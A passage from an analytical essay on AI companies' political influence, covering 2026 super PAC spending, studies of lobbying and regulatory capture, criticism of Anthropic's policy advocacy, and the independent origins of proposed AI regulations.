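AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on federal races by early November, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), which uses federal filings. Groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million of this, and groups that favour a lighter approach spent $27.9 million.

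| Groups | Main donors | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost the three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic (nonprofit only), Amodei, Anthropic staff | Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

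These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so a group did well if it backed Democrats or attacked Republicans, whatever it said about AI. Success rates can also mislead because super PACs tend to support candidates who are already winning. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC whose candidates won 91 per cent of their races. They won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races (56 per cent), where money might have mattered.

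The AI groups mostly avoided such races too. By late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Their advertising did not amount to a public debate about AI either. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

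Scott Wiener's election to Congress may be the most important result for AI law. He wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and had Public First's support, but he was running in a safe Democratic area of San Francisco and could well have won without that support.

### Research on industry influence

Spending figures can't show what companies want from officials. To investigate this, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 expert interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

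Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to gain an advantage over competitors, and two of them doubted this was happening. One said that developers weren't yet making enough money to worry about keeping others out. The other said that legal barriers were irrelevant because a training run could cost a billion dollars, which already excluded nearly everyone.

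The study therefore found concern about pressure for weaker rules, the reverse of what Sacks alleges. But it records opinions from before any state had passed a frontier safety law, and one of the reasons is out of date because Anthropic now earns tens of billions of dollars a year and has a great deal to protect.

Wei and colleagues also asked how companies exert influence. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, funding or shaping academic research in 10, and donations in only four. To set the agenda, a company might publish its own safety policy so that officials treat it as the starting point for a law. Several interviewees worried about this, and Anthropic's voluntary 2023 policy was one example. Another expert described large companies that want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors must catch up. SB 53 fits that description fairly well.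 This kind of influence costs little, which may explain how a company with a small lobbying budget can affect policy.

Yew and Judge (2025) studied the use of safety as an argument against regulation. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), they found that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. A lab might say, for example, that its own tests and filters are so good that the government needn't require any. This pressure for weaker rules is hard to recognise because the company talks about danger as much as a safety advocate would. Yew and Judge explain how this can work but do not count how often companies do it.

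Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, advocacy groups and others had sent to federal agencies in 40 consultations on AI, and compared how much evidence each kind of commenter cited. A business comment of typical length had about four citations, compared with nearly ten for a university's and about nine for an advocacy group's. Businesses were therefore not overwhelming officials with technical material, which is one way an industry can capture its regulator. Tran and colleagues point out that citing so little evidence is inconsistent with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

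The study does not show whether the comments asked for stricter or weaker rules, because the researchers did not record this. It also can't show whether the comments had any influence, since officials may ignore a well-sourced comment but take a phone call from a chief executive.

### The charge that lobbying weakens the rules

The Campaign Legal Center argues that a very small group of companies and investors is drowning out everyone else, so AI companies "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". The supposed harm is that officials block, delay or weaken rules that would have protected the public. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

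He was wrong about the super PACs, since groups that want regulation outspent the others by about 60 per cent. He has a better case on lobbying. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, all among the ten biggest-spending technology companies, opposed state AI laws, and that President Trump issued an order against such laws in December 2025. But the order also matched what Trump and Sacks already believed, so the companies may have agreed with the government rather than influenced it.

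The opposite charge has to pass the same tests as Sacks's. The companies' requests are easy to establish, such as OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 and to the Massachusetts reviews, but their influence is harder to establish. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after heavy lobbying, but the Senate threw out the moratorium on state laws, and Illinois passed its audit requirement with OpenAI's support. The clearest success is Nvidia's campaign against the GAIN AI Act, the 2025 chip bill. Anyone who thinks chip controls protect national security therefore has at least as much reason to worry about Nvidia's lobbying as about Anthropic's.

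Nobody can point to a disaster that a defeated bill would have prevented, so the argument that lobbying does harm is about risk, and particularly about timing. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants far stricter limits than any frontier lab has proposed. He classes company influence as reversible, because a later government can resist lobbying that an earlier one gave in to. The release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. If lobbying delays a law by two years, the delay therefore does little damage unless such a model appears in that time, in which case the damage is permanent. The opposite charge is more serious than an ordinary complaint about lobbying only for people who think such a model could arrive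 soon.

Some of Anthropic's critics on this side object to the company's conduct rather than to a particular law. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the Center accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the Center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

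The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words but would disagree about what to do next. A safety researcher might want a law strict enough to stop Anthropic, while an accelerationist might want Anthropic to stop asking for laws. The statement is therefore evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but not of support for any particular policy. The Center also organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which both Amodei and Altman signed, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, has been a safety adviser to Anthropic's competitor xAI.

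Anthropic's standing defence against this kind of criticism is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the front. The document setting out how Claude should behave calls this "a calculated bet", in a passage that Lansing quotes. The bet is hard to test because nobody can observe how fast the others would have gone without Anthropic, and Amodei himself concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. The dropped commitment is more awkward for the company. Anthropic now says that voluntary promises aren't enough and that the law should bind every lab. Its own broken promise is a good reason to believe the first claim, and also to be careful about letting the company write the law.

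### Profit and the merits of a rule

Both charges often assume that a policy is bad because a company would profit from it, which doesn't follow. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from a law requiring them in every flat, and the law still saves lives. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and that industry influence brought about. By that definition, a good policy isn't capture, even if companies profit from it.

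The fact that a company would profit from a rule is still weak evidence that the rule is bad. Suppose half of all proposed AI rules would benefit the public, and a company backs all the rules that would raise its profits and no others. Because bad rules more often protect someone's market, suppose it backs 60 per cent of the bad rules and 40 per cent of the good ones. A rule it backs then has a 40 per cent chance of being good, down from 50 per cent before its view was known. The company's support is a reason to examine the rule more closely, but not to reject it.

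Suppose a scientist with no stake in the matter supports 80 per cent of good rules and 20 per cent of bad ones. If she supports this rule, the chance that it is good rises from 40 to about 73 per cent, so her opinion easily outweighs the company's motive. This holds only if she judged the rule for herself. If she is alarmed mainly by test results that the company published about its own unreleased model, her support is much weaker evidence.

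Suspicion of a lab's lobbying is most useful when it concerns the details of a policy. A lab and independent experts may agree that outside evaluators should test frontier models, but the lab also has views on who pays the evaluators and what happens when they find a problem. If the lab's proposal differs from the experts' and every difference makes things easier for the lab, self-interest is a good explanation. Anthropic's leaked draft bill looked bad for this reason.

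Support for a bill is better evidence of a company's intentions when the bill might pass and would bind the company. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* notes that companies can float sweeping ideas knowing that they are "unlikely to go anywhere", and later claim that they warned everyone. By that measure, Anthropic's endorsement of the Massachusetts reviews is better evidence than an essay about what Congress should do.

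Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that the regulation it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors" (quoted in Lansing). The warning appeared in the filing that companies must publish before selling shares. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so the warning is more credible than a blog post. But companies use that part of the filing to list anything that could conceivably go wrong, because listing a risk protects them if it happens. So the warning shows that Anthropic thinks the policies it advocates might hurt it, not that it expects them to.

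The same reasoning applies to the accusers. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some complaints about regulatory capture, particularly those that serve the interests of the companies making them, such as Andreessen Horowitz. Lighter rules might still be the right policy even though the firm would profit from them.

### Who asked first

Most of the policies in dispute had independent support before any frontier lab took them up, so the labs can't have invented them for their own benefit.

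The March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause also proposed a dedicated AI regulator, audits and certification, oversight of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading computer scientists, signed it two months before Altman told the Senate that he wanted licensing. Musk, who was setting up xAI at about the same time, also signed it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who were mostly academics, wrote that governments should be ready to license the development of the most powerful systems and to halt it if necessary. Anthropic first asked for a power to block models two years later.

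| Policy | Earlier backers outside the frontier labs | When a lab took it up |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator and outside audits | Signers of the March 2023 letter | OpenAI in May 2023, though it later dropped licensing; Anthropic in June 2026 |
| A coordinated slowdown | The same | Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 |
| Controls on chipmaking machines | A federal commission on AI and national security, in 2021 | Anthropic, by 2025 |
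| Legal limits on autonomous weapons | A coalition of human rights groups, from 2013 | Anthropic in 2026 |
| A ban on agencies buying bulk personal data | A majority of the House in 2024 | Anthropic in 2026 |
| An antitrust exemption | Few | Anthropic in September 2026 |

The antitrust exemption is the exception. The labs requested it, and most of the antitrust experts the Chamber of Commerce asked opposed it. It has the least independent support of these policies, and it also gives the most reason to suspect the labs' motives, because it would most directly let competitors agree to sell less.

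Independent support doesn't prove that a policy is wise, because independent scientists disagree. In August 2024 Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Anthropic supported the bill two weeks later, but much less enthusiastically. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had recently founded an AI company, opposed it because she thought it would hurt academic research and open-source work. Scientists are even more divided over open-weight models, which many of them need for their research.

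The public also wants more regulation, at least in general. In February 2026, Anthropic cited a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 per cent of voters said the risks outweighed the benefits. Anthropic had an interest in choosing a favourable poll, but the NBC result supports the same conclusion. Neither poll shows that people would support a particular testing law once they had heard about its costs. Rogelberg cites a survey of over 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

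In NBC's November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote. The two questions aren't comparable, because the exit poll included data centres, and people's worries about their electricity bills and water have nothing to do with frontier safety. Lasher promised to protect "our kids, our jobs, our environment", none of which is the main subject of the laws that Anthropic and Sacks are arguing about. Every frontier lab needs more data centres, but voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November.
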